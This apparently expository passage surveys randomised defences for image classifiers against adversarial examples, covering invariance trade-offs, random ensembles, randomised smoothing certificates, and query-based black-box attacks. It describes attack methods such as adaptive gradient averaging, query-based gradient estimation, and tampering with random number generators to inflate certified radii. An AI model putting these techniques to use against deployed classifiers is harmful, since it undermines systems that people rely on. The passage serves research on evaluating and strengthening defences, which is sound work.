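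The defence adds a random number θ, with mean 1 and variance σ², to every input. This adds noise and also shifts inputs to the right by 1 on average, much as heavy processing makes images unlike those a network was trained on. The developer can respond by retraining, which moves the boundary between the classes from 0 to 1, and then taking a majority vote over many draws of θ.

In the theorem, σ and ε are both 1. The theorem assumes that the developer gains invariance only by moving the boundary, and adds voting at the end, with a very large number of draws. Invariance here means how often the defended classifier agrees with the original one. As the boundary moves from 0 to 1 and voting begins, agreement and clean accuracy rise, while robust accuracy strictly falls.

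Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The next table compares this with the share of all inputs that are correct under attack. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, for a budget of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.

| Classifier | Correct before the attack (%) | Still correct, among those correct before (%) | Correct under attack, among all inputs (%) |
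|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| With the random shift | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| After retraining | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| After retraining and voting | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

For the retrained classifier, for example, the calculation is

$$\frac{\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})}{\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})} = \frac{63.8\%}{76.0\%} = 83.9\%,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

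The random shift improves robustness by the first measure but reduces it by the second, and retraining partly reverses both effects. The shift makes the classifier wrong on many inputs near the boundary, where an attacker could have changed its answer anyway. The inputs it still gets right are mostly easy ones, so a larger share of them stays correct under attack. A classifier that always answers +1 would score 100% on the first measure because no attack changes its answer, even though it misclassifies about half of all inputs.

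A developer should therefore trust the share of all inputs. At the theorem's budget of 1, that share is exactly 50% for every classifier in the table. The share among previously correct inputs falls from 70.4% with the random shift to 65.8% after retraining and 59.4% after voting only because clean accuracy rises. The theorem is correct for the measure it uses, but in this setting the attacker fools no more inputs on average.

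### What voting does

In this model, voting over many draws recreates the original classifier, which removes any effect of the randomness, good or bad. Once retraining has corrected the shift, the noise is equally likely to push an input either way, so the majority always agrees with the sign of $x$.

At a budget of 0.5, where the effect was bad, voting raises accuracy under attack from 63.8% to 69.1%. At a budget of 2, the same formulas give 24.0% for the retrained classifier without voting and 15.9% with it. A budget that large lets the attacker fool the classifier on most inputs. A single random draw still gives each of those inputs some chance of being classified correctly, but a majority vote removes that chance.

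In real networks, voting over noisy copies of a picture generally produces a new classifier with smoother boundaries than the original, and it can be more robust (see "Using noise to obtain a guarantee"). But the result of the vote hardly varies, so the attacker effectively faces a fixed target.

### The same attack before and after fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues also tested the conflict on Imagenette. They defended a ResNet-34, which started with 96.9% accuracy, using a reduced form of BaRT with up to six transformations: noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, rounding, and random deletion of frequencies. They then fine-tuned the network on transformed pictures for 30 passes through the training data. They ran the same attack before and after fine-tuning, with 200 steps and a budget of 8/255, and decided each prediction by a vote over 500 draws.

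Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Stopping early did not help, because robustness had already dropped significantly before clean accuracy recovered. The choice of measure can't explain this result, because an attack that succeeds on nearly every picture leaves accuracy under attack close to zero.

The strength of the attack might partly explain why the fine-tuned system had hardly any protection. The attack used a single random draw per step, and a network that reacts erratically to the transformations gives erratic gradients. Gao and colleagues observed that networks trained on noisier images produced smoother perturbations, and they say that training for invariance smooths the gradient. Fine-tuning may therefore have made existing adversarial examples easier to find, without creating many new ones.

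With Gaussian noise as the defence, fine-tuning had a similar but weaker effect. Before fine-tuning, an attack aiming for one chosen label hardly ever worked at noise levels of 0.3 or more (on a scale from 0 to 1). Afterwards, it worked much more often. The appendix gives exact figures for a similar CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Attack success before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Attack success after (%) |
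|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 52.1 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 77.9 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 12.3 |

The attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of protection here, because a network that is usually wrong has few correct answers to lose. At a noise level of 0.5, fine-tuning raised the rate at which the attack obtained its chosen label from 0% to 18.1%, but it also raised accuracy on unattacked pictures from 12.3%, little better than guessing among ten classes, to 71.1%. Even if every successful attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one, roughly half of all pictures would still be classified correctly. The share would be lower if the attack also pushed pictures to wrong labels it wasn't aiming for, and an attack aiming for any wrong label would do better. Still, the fine-tuned network almost certainly classified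 more pictures correctly under attack than the original network did.

### A study that seems to find the opposite

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) concluded that perturbing the input offers almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network was trained with the perturbations. This training therefore seems to create the protection, whereas Gao and colleagues say that it removes it.

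Their clearest example of failure is a defence that discards half of an image's frequencies before passing it to a network that had not trained on such images. Accuracy was up to 50% under an attack that ignored the defence, and 0% once the attack took it into account. Their main example of success is RobustNet, which adds random noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference. RobustNet stayed fairly robust under adaptive attacks, although averaging the gradient over ten draws of the noise reduced its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD.

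They also tried adding noise to the network's weights. With a noise level of 0.02 at inference alone, the network did no better than random guessing. Training with the same noise restored its clean accuracy, and a level of 0.07 then made it more robust but reduced its clean accuracy somewhat.

The two papers can both be right because they measure accuracy over different sets of pictures. Dziedzic and Krishnan use all the test pictures, so a network that guesses at random scores badly. Gao and colleagues discard pictures that the network misclassified before the attack, so the same network can score very well. In the CIFAR-10 table above, training looks harmful by one measure and helpful by the other.

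Dziedzic and Krishnan's favourable evidence also comes from a somewhat different defence, RobustNet, which perturbs every layer. They found noise in a single layer ineffective, including noise added only to the input, so their results give little support to a system that only perturbs the input image. RobustNet combined with adversarial training was more robust than adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But they acknowledge that RobustNet's randomness hides gradients, so a stronger attack might reduce that advantage.

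### Separating the two sources of robustness

Neither paper tests a network that trained on the transformations but receives unaltered pictures at inference. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the deployed system's robustness comes from the training or from the inference step. A developer can find out by measuring robust accuracy $R$ for three systems, each against the strongest adaptive attack available for that system:

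$$\underbrace{R_{\text{trained, on}} - R_{\text{untrained, off}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{trained, off}} - R_{\text{untrained, off}}\big)}_{\text{from training}} + \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{trained, on}} - R_{\text{trained, off}}\big)}_{\text{from the inference step}}$$

"On" and "off" refer to the inference-time transformation, and "trained" means trained on the transformations. All three figures should cover every test picture, and the attacks must be equally thorough. If the attack on the random system stops too early, the resulting error will look like a gain from the inference step.

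Some earlier results provide part of this comparison. Addepalli and colleagues' network reached 34.4% on CIFAR-10 without changing anything at inference, so training produced the whole gain. The improvement in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* came from training against attacks designed to survive the transformations. These examples suggest training supplies most of the lasting robustness, but they cover only two designs. Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned transformations kept 29.9% on CIFAR-10, but their published comparison can't show how much of that would have remained without the transformations.

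A developer can also measure invariance directly by classifying many transformed copies of each picture and counting how often the answer matches the one for the untransformed picture. The developer should do this separately for ordinary pictures and successfully attacked ones.

| Answers on ordinary pictures | Answers on attacked pictures | Likely effect of the inference step |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Adds almost nothing |
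| Unsteady | Unsteady | Disrupts attacks, but also causes errors |
| Steady | Unsteady | May protect, if no attack can find steadier pictures |

Most defenders hope for the result in the last row, and ordinary attacks do produce it. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that predictions were far less stable near adversarial pictures than near ordinary ones. They measured this with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the network's output curves around a picture, and found that it was about ten times as large for adversarial pictures. Adding noise therefore often restored the correct label.

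That instability arises largely because ordinary attacks, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack on random resizing, move the picture only just past the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a "recovery window". As they add more noise to an attacked picture, the network outputs the attacker's label at first, then the correct one, and eventually some other wrong label. Making the attack's perturbation somewhat larger, though still imperceptible in their examples, narrows the window until it disappears.

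### Transformations held out of training

Using a transformation only at inference seems to avoid the conflict, because the network has had no chance to learn to ignore it. But invariance to one transformation sometimes extends to others. In Laermann and colleagues' experiments, invariance to noise extended to JPEG compression but not to rotations. If the network already ignores the new transformation, applying it at inference adds little protection. Otherwise, the transformation will probably cause errors on ordinary pictures too.

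The developer therefore needs a transformation that changes the classifier's predictions only on attacked pictures, but an attacker who doesn't know which transformation the system uses can still prepare for it. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a Carlini–Wagner attack and a network trained without any of the transformations. The columns show the transformation the system used, and the figures are accuracy in per cent. SVD compression rebuilds a picture from its strongest patterns.

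| Attack prepared for | Frequency compression | Rounding to 4 bits | SVD compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Frequency compression | 0.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.5 | 48.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
| Laplace noise | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 46.7 |

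An attack prepared for Laplace noise, which occasionally produces very large changes, worked best against all the transformations except frequency compression. It even beat the attack prepared for Gaussian noise when the system used Gaussian noise (23.8% against 51.5%). An attacker who prepares for a strong disturbance is thus also prepared for many others. Preparing for frequency compression helped much less, so keeping the transformation secret still helps somewhat when the attacker guesses poorly.

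These attacks accounted for only one random draw, and Dziedzic and Krishnan could reduce accuracy to 0% by accounting for more than one. The attack also searched for the smallest successful perturbation instead of using a fixed budget, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for a budget of 8/255.

The kind of transformation also mattered surprisingly little for the defender. Against attacks that ignored the defence, five very different transformations restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and all five worked best when they changed the picture by about the same amount. Swapping one transformation for another of equal strength is therefore unlikely to help much. A developer who holds some transformations out of training should choose ones that change the picture differently from those used in training, such as a rotation for a network trained on noise,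 and then check how much clean accuracy drops.

### Whether a random classifier can beat a fixed one

The conflict with invariance raises the more general question of whether randomness can ever make a classifier more robust. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled attack and defence as a game and proved that for any fixed classifier there is a random mixture with a lower worst-case loss. The mixture usually applies the original classifier, and sometimes a second one that does best against the optimal attack on the original. An attack that fools one then tends to fail on the other.

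The theorem requires the attacker to incur a small penalty for each input they alter, or for the distance they move it. Pinot and colleagues consider this realistic, since an attacker could hardly alter every image that reaches a self-driving car's camera. Without the penalty, the result changes in their own example of two normal distributions, because the attacker moves every input towards the boundary and the ordinary classifier is still the best reply. The same reasoning applies to the one-number model with a budget of 0.5. A random classifier is an average of fixed ones, and no fixed one beats the sign rule on the moved inputs, so no defence can exceed 69.1%.

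Pinot and colleagues mixed an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on adversarial images made against the first. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then showed that the mixture was less robust than the adversarially trained network alone.

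The original test used PGD on the average loss of the two networks, which is EOT computed exactly. That attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, and the input is 0.9 units from each. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 can cross either boundary by moving straight towards it, which fools the system half the time. The average gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries. Moving one unit that way covers only 0.71 units towards each, so the attack fools neither classifier and the system looks perfectly robust.

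For each classifier in turn, Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack adds a perturbation aimed at that classifier, rescales the total perturbation to fit the budget, and keeps the change if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. This approach also applies to input transformations, especially when a system chooses among a few very different ones. A tester should attack some of them separately as well as averaging over all of them.

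In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Choosing between them at random is better than using the better one alone if and only if

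$$p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

The best strategy is then to choose between the networks with a fair coin, and the attacker succeeds with average probability $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p)$. If an attacker can fool each network on 50% of inputs, and on 20% of inputs needs a different perturbation for each, mixing reduces the attacker's success rate from 50% to 40%. Mixing can't reduce this rate below half the attacker's success rate against the weaker network or the full rate against the stronger one, whichever is smaller.

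The limit also rules out Pinot and colleagues' 55% accuracy. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker could fool Pinot and colleagues' second network on every input, so $\eta_2$ was 100%. The first network was wrong on at least 58% of inputs. The attacker's success rate must then be at least 50%, so accuracy can be at most 50%.

The same theorem applies to input transformations, because a system that randomly draws one of two transformations is choosing between the classifiers $F(t_1(x))$ and $F(t_2(x))$. If $F$ is fully invariant, these are the same classifier, so every perturbation that fools one fools the other, and $p$ is zero. Randomness can help only if the two classifiers make mistakes under different perturbations and are about equally robust. Training the network to give the same output for both transformations works against the first condition, although it may also lower $\eta_1$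 and $\eta_2$.

Even a useful mixture may not need its randomness. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) take up this question in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, and for two classes a short argument goes a long way. Suppose that a system flips a fair coin between two networks that look for cats. One fixed alternative answers "cat" if either network does, and another answers "cat" only if both do. Take an attacked cat photograph:

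- If one perturbation fools both networks, both fixed alternatives fail, and the random system is always wrong.
- If the attacker can fool only one network at a time, the "both" rule fails and the "either" rule holds, while the random system is wrong half the time.
- If the attacker can fool neither network, all three systems are right.

In each case, the random system's error is the average of the errors of the two fixed rules. The same is true for photographs without a cat, with the two rules swapped. One of the rules must therefore be at least as robust overall as the random system. The argument holds only if the attacker faces no penalty, so it doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem. It also doesn't directly extend to more than two classes.

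The fixed rule runs both networks on every picture, whereas the coin flip runs only one. Saving computation may be the best reason to mix networks at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method produces random mixtures about as robust as adversarially trained networks and ordinary ensembles, with a fraction of the computation. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result for classifiers that add noise to their inputs. If a developer fixes enough random draws in advance and reuses them for every picture, the resulting deterministic classifier has, with high probability, a closely related loss under attack.

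### Splitting the task into independent parts

Gao and colleagues suggest a different use of randomness, in which the developer divides the task into parts that can each be solved separately and the system chooses among them at random. They mention spoken keywords, which a system can recognise from separate frequency bands, and pictures divided into independent patches. An attack on one part should not transfer to the others, so the attacker would have to spread the budget across all of them. This is a way to make $p$ in the theorem about mixtures large without making the classifier inconsistent on ordinary inputs.

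Whether splitting a picture adds robustness depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. Suppose a system classifies either the left or the right half of a photograph. Under the usual limit of 8 levels per pixel value, the attacker can use the full 8 levels in both halves at once. If each half has a perturbation that fools the system, the attacker can apply both within the budget and fool it whichever half it classifies. So $p$ is zero, and splitting the picture adds no robustness.

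A limit on the total Euclidean size of the perturbation favours the defender more. Two perturbations of size $r$ in separate halves have a combined size of $\sqrt{2}\,r$, and perturbations of size $r$ in each of $n$ equal parts have a combined size of $\sqrt{n}\,r$. An attacker who can only place a small sticker on the scene may be unable to reach more than one part.

The network must also recognise the object from each part alone, which could be difficult because half a photograph may show only a cat's tail. Gao and colleagues suggested the idea but did not build such a defence. Two years later, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) still listed random preprocessing that withstands averaged attacks among the problems for future research.

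## Using noise to obtain a guarantee

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input image, each with Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and takes a majority vote. The developer can then prove that no sufficiently small perturbation changes the result. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the largest guarantee the vote can support.

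### From a vote to a proof

Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier, usually a network trained on noisy pictures. For a picture $x$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to return after the system adds noise η with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ labels noisy copies of the cat photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of at least $p_A$, which is above one half. Then $g$ returns "tabby cat" for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

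$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With noise of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a probability of at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier would lose the most from a perturbation δ, out of all those that label at least 90% of the noisy copies correctly. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning "tabby cat" falls to

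$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With a perturbation of size 0.4, "cat" still gets at least 68.5% of the votes, and its share can't fall to 50% until the size reaches 0.64. Since $f$ might have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone. The KL bound that Zhang and Liang used for randomised discretization gives a radius of only 0.4 in this example.

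Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it:

1. It classifies a few noisy copies, such as 100, and notes the most common class.
2. It classifies many new copies, such as 100,000, and counts how often that class appears.
3. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound, a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

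The class has to win about 90.3% of 100,000 votes, or about 93% of 1,000, to establish that $p_A$ is at least 0.9. Certifying large radii takes a lot of computation. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.5σ with 100 copies and only 3.8σ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture.

A deployed system doesn't have to certify every picture it receives. The developer can measure certified accuracy in advance, as the share of test pictures that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. In use, the system can vote over fewer copies and abstain if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12% of unattacked pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

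### How the radius compares with the usual budgets

A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture has a Euclidean norm of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2,$$

which is 19 times the radius in the example. A radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change a single value by 163 levels, but if they spread the change evenly over the picture, they get only 0.42 of a level per value.

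More noise can't close this gap. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white. A better calculation wouldn't help either, because the flat-boundary classifier is a counterexample for any perturbation longer than $R$, including one that changes every value by 8 levels.

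The gap is narrower for small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every value has a norm of 1.74. Among the many earlier methods listed in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), the best that uses the same noise for every picture certified 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1.75. Against attacks that change each value by up to 8/255, adversarially trained networks reached 46% accuracy in 2017 and about 73% by 2024. Those two figures are upper limits because a better attack could lower them. The 25% is guaranteed, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling.

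A certificate at radius 0.5 and a test at 8/255 therefore cover different sets of perturbations. For large photographs, smoothing offers almost no guarantee at the perturbation sizes used in most empirical tests.

### Why adapting to the defence doesn't help

The theorem covers every perturbation inside the radius, however the attacker finds it. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise level and averages gradients over any number of draws. Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on unpredictability, since a vote over enough noisy copies gives almost the same answer every time.

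An attacker can still use a larger perturbation or choose a picture for which the system has no certificate. They can also make the system abstain. In the example, a perturbation of 0.4 is well inside the certified radius but may reduce the cat's share to 68.5%. A system that votes over 100 copies and requires 99.9% confidence would then abstain about a third of the time.

The certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. If someone has already used a perturbation larger than the radius to make the classifier label the cat image "desktop computer", the system may certify that label.

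The theorem holds for any classifier, but it's useful only if the classifier recognises noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs at the same noise level they used for voting. Before such training, Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had only 12.3% clean accuracy at a noise level of 0.5. Salman (2021) explains in *Denoised smoothing*, a Microsoft Research post, that voting over noise gives poor labels and trivial guarantees for public image-recognition services because their networks weren't trained on heavy noise.

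Training and inference no longer conflict here, because the less the noise changes the network's predictions, the higher $p_A$ is and the larger the radius. But a useful network can't be completely invariant to the noise. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any picture into any other, so complete invariance would mean giving nearly every input the same label.

Changing the noise between training and inference would only lower $p_A$. A developer who also wants to change the transformations at inference can apply them after adding the noise. The theorem allows $f$ to be any function, even a random one, so $f$ can include rounding, JPEG compression or a random shift. If the system instead rounds to eight colour levels before adding the noise, a perturbation of 8 levels can grow to 36, and the certified radius would apply only to distances between rounded pictures.

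### Removing the noise before classifying

Retraining a large network on noise takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Denoised smoothing, an alternative from Salman and colleagues, puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy. The denoiser counts as part of $f$, so the proof still holds.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier, without retraining either. Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps, but the classifiers did better when the model estimated the clean picture in one step, perhaps because each further step adds new noise and destroys some information. One step is also much faster, which matters when the system has to process thousands of noisy copies of each picture.

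The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. Its first row converts each radius into an equal change to every pixel value.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal change to every value (levels) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 1.97 |
| Network trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Network trained on noise with a consistency loss | 50 | 44 | 24 | 17 |
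| Custom denoiser and ordinary classifier (Salman and colleagues) | 33 | 14 | – | – |
| Diffusion model and ordinary classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The consistency loss helped mainly at the larger radii. At a radius of 0.5 it gained one point, while accuracy on clean images was 55% instead of 67%.

The system with the diffusion model was 82.8% accurate on clean pictures at its best setting for radius 0.5. Much of its lead probably comes from its classifier, which was trained on additional data and is far larger than the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues used. But the main benefit of denoising is that it allows such a classifier to be used unchanged. At radius 3.0, the system was about 10 points behind the best specially trained network, which certified 23.4%.

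Unlike DiffPure's measured robustness, these certified figures can't fall under stronger attacks.

A denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a picture unlike anything the classifier trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They start with random noise, adjust it with a method similar to PGD until the denoised picture confuses the classifier, and train the classifier on that picture. They report new best certified results for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) changes the denoising process instead, and reports higher robust accuracy than Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet at noise levels of 1.5 and 2.0.

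### Certifying rotations and brightness

The same theorem can certify a system against transformations if the system randomises the transformation instead of the pixels. For rotations, the system draws many angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, rotates a copy of the picture by each angle, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. This is randomised smoothing in one dimension, the angle. If σ is 15 degrees and at least 90% of the copies get the label "tabby cat", the label should withstand any rotation of up to 15 × 1.28 ≈ 19 degrees.

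The argument requires that applying two transformations in a row gives the same result as applying one larger transformation. This holds exactly for adding brightness, as long as no pixel value reaches black or white, but only approximately for rotation. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and pushes the corners out of the frame, so rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 15. A valid certificate has to include a bound on that difference, which can be covered, for example, by adding enough pixel noise.

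These guarantees are much easier to obtain at useful sizes than guarantees against pixel changes, because the attacker controls one number instead of 150,528. They also cover much less, since a certificate for rotations of up to 19 degrees gives no protection against an attacker who edits the pixels directly instead of rotating the image.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Hong and colleagues report certifying the largest share of pictures at large radii. On ImageNet, they certify 62% at a radius of 0.5, 50% at 2.0 and 43% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, they certify 70% at 1.75, compared with 25% for the earlier methods that use the same noise for every picture. In their method, a small network computes from each picture how much noise to add to each pixel, along with a fixed offset to add to the picture.

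These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The small network computes the noise and offset from the clean picture, and the proof assumes that both stay the same when the attacker changes the picture. A deployed system receives only the changed picture, so it would compute different values. Hong and colleagues argue that the noise may depend on the clean picture because a certificate always concerns one particular clean picture. That makes the mathematics consistent, but the classifier it describes cannot be run on an attacked picture without the original.

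The offset makes the problem worse. Hong and colleagues train the small network together with the classifier, and they observe that it produces large offsets. In principle, the network could learn to mark each clean picture with a pattern that reveals the picture's class. Under the assumptions of the proof, the attacker can't remove that mark, so the certified radius could become very large without the classifier becoming any more robust.

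*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the guarantee still holds when the noise level varies between pictures, as long as it is constant throughout each certified region. An attacker who stays inside the region then can't change the noise level.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network by a linear function near the picture, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and sample from that distribution instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. They report better certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing without training on noise, and that the method runs up to 494 times as fast on small devices.

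However, their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, not the error in the approximation itself. Their derivation assumes small noise, but on an ImageNet picture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a typical Euclidean norm of 194, about sixteen times the norm of changing every value by 8 levels. A linear approximation is unlikely to be accurate so far from the picture, so the result is better read as an estimate of the radius than as a proof.

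*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input, so its certificates have no chance of error. It argues that even smoothing's usual error rate, below 0.1%, is unacceptable in applications that need absolute guarantees. In most other applications, a bigger problem is probably that smoothing can't certify many pictures.

### When the random numbers are not random

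The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and has the stated strength. Suppose $f$ has a flat boundary 0.64 from the cat photograph. With noise of 0.5, 90% of copies get the label "tabby cat", and the system correctly reports a radius of 0.64. If someone secretly halves the noise, 99.5% of copies get that label. The system still uses 0.5 in the formula and reports a radius of 1.28, twice the true distance.

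In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) made a subtler attack of this kind by altering the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. One version sometimes turned negative noise positive, and another sometimes moved the noise closer to zero. They tested both on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a nominal noise level of 0.25.

The largest exaggeration was 81-fold, for a single picture, and came from a version that made all the noise positive. A standard test for normal distributions easily detects this change. The mildest version that made some noise positive raised the reported radius by more than half on 9% of pictures, and by up to 18 times. The mildest version that moved noise towards zero raised it by more than half on 7% of pictures, and by up to 6 times. That version passed the same test at the threshold Dahiya and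 colleagues used.

An exaggerated radius matters because attacks start to succeed a short distance beyond the true one. Dahiya and colleagues report that when Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images, they succeeded on 17% at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

The attacker needs control over the software or hardware that supplies the random numbers, which is far more access than most threat models allow. Someone with that access might be able to replace the classifier. But altering the random numbers is harder to notice, because accuracy hardly changes and the generator may belong to a cloud provider that the developer never inspects.

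NIST's standard tests of random bits reliably detected the mildest versions of the attack only when Dahiya and colleagues ran them on more than 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the three most sensitive tests is 100. No single test reliably detected every version, so the researchers advise developers to run several tests on about 100,000 samples and to test the finished Gaussian noise as well as the bits.

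## Facing attackers who can only query the model

Most attackers have only black-box access to a deployed classifier, which may return a score for every class or just the winning label. Random input changes are a more natural defence here than in a white-box setting, because the attacker has to infer the gradient from small differences between outputs, and randomness makes those differences harder to measure. However, randomness also lets an attacker resubmit the same image in the hope that a different random change will make the classifier get it wrong.

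### Finding a direction from queries

An attacker who sees scores tracks the lead $f(x)$ of the correct class over the runner-up. To find out what reduces the lead, they query the cat photograph $x$ and a copy with a small random change $u$ of size μ, and compute

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

A single estimate is nearly useless because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the attacker averages many. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, a step along the average of 100 estimates changes the lead about 18% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. With 3,000 estimates, the figure is about 70%. The attacker steps along the average, projects the picture back into the budget as in PGD, and repeats.

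Random search does not need the gradient. The attacker tries a random change to the input and keeps it only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. The Square attack, one of the strongest of this kind, changes square patches at random positions.

An attacker who sees only labels can start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original as long as the wrong label holds. At the boundary between the two labels, some small random changes restore the correct label and others leave it wrong. Averaging the changes that leave it wrong gives a direction away from the correct class. Each label carries much less information than a set of scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-based ones need thousands.

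### Small noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to every incoming picture and classify it once. For a linear score with weights $w$, the attacker's comparison of two queries becomes

$$\underbrace{\mu\, w\cdot u}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\nu\, w\cdot(v_1-v_2)}_{\text{noise}},$$

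where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two noise draws. If the defender's noise is as large as the attacker's change, the noise term is typically 1.4 times the signal. Random search then misjudges about 30% of its candidates, or 39% if the defender's noise is twice as large. An attacker who estimates the gradient needs $1+2(\nu/\mu)^2$ times as many queries for the same accuracy, which is three times as many in the first case and nine in the second.

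The weights affect the signal and the noise equally, so they cancel out of this ratio. Training the network to be less sensitive to noise therefore doesn't remove the protection, at least in the linear case. Qin and colleagues use such training to add more noise without losing much accuracy. However, a network trained on Gaussian noise may still respond strongly to square patches, which would help the Square attack.

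Qin and colleagues also prove that increasing the ratio ν/μ raises a bound on the number of queries an attack needs. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is an upper bound. It gives the most queries the attack could need, but a defender wants a lower bound, which would guarantee a minimum number.

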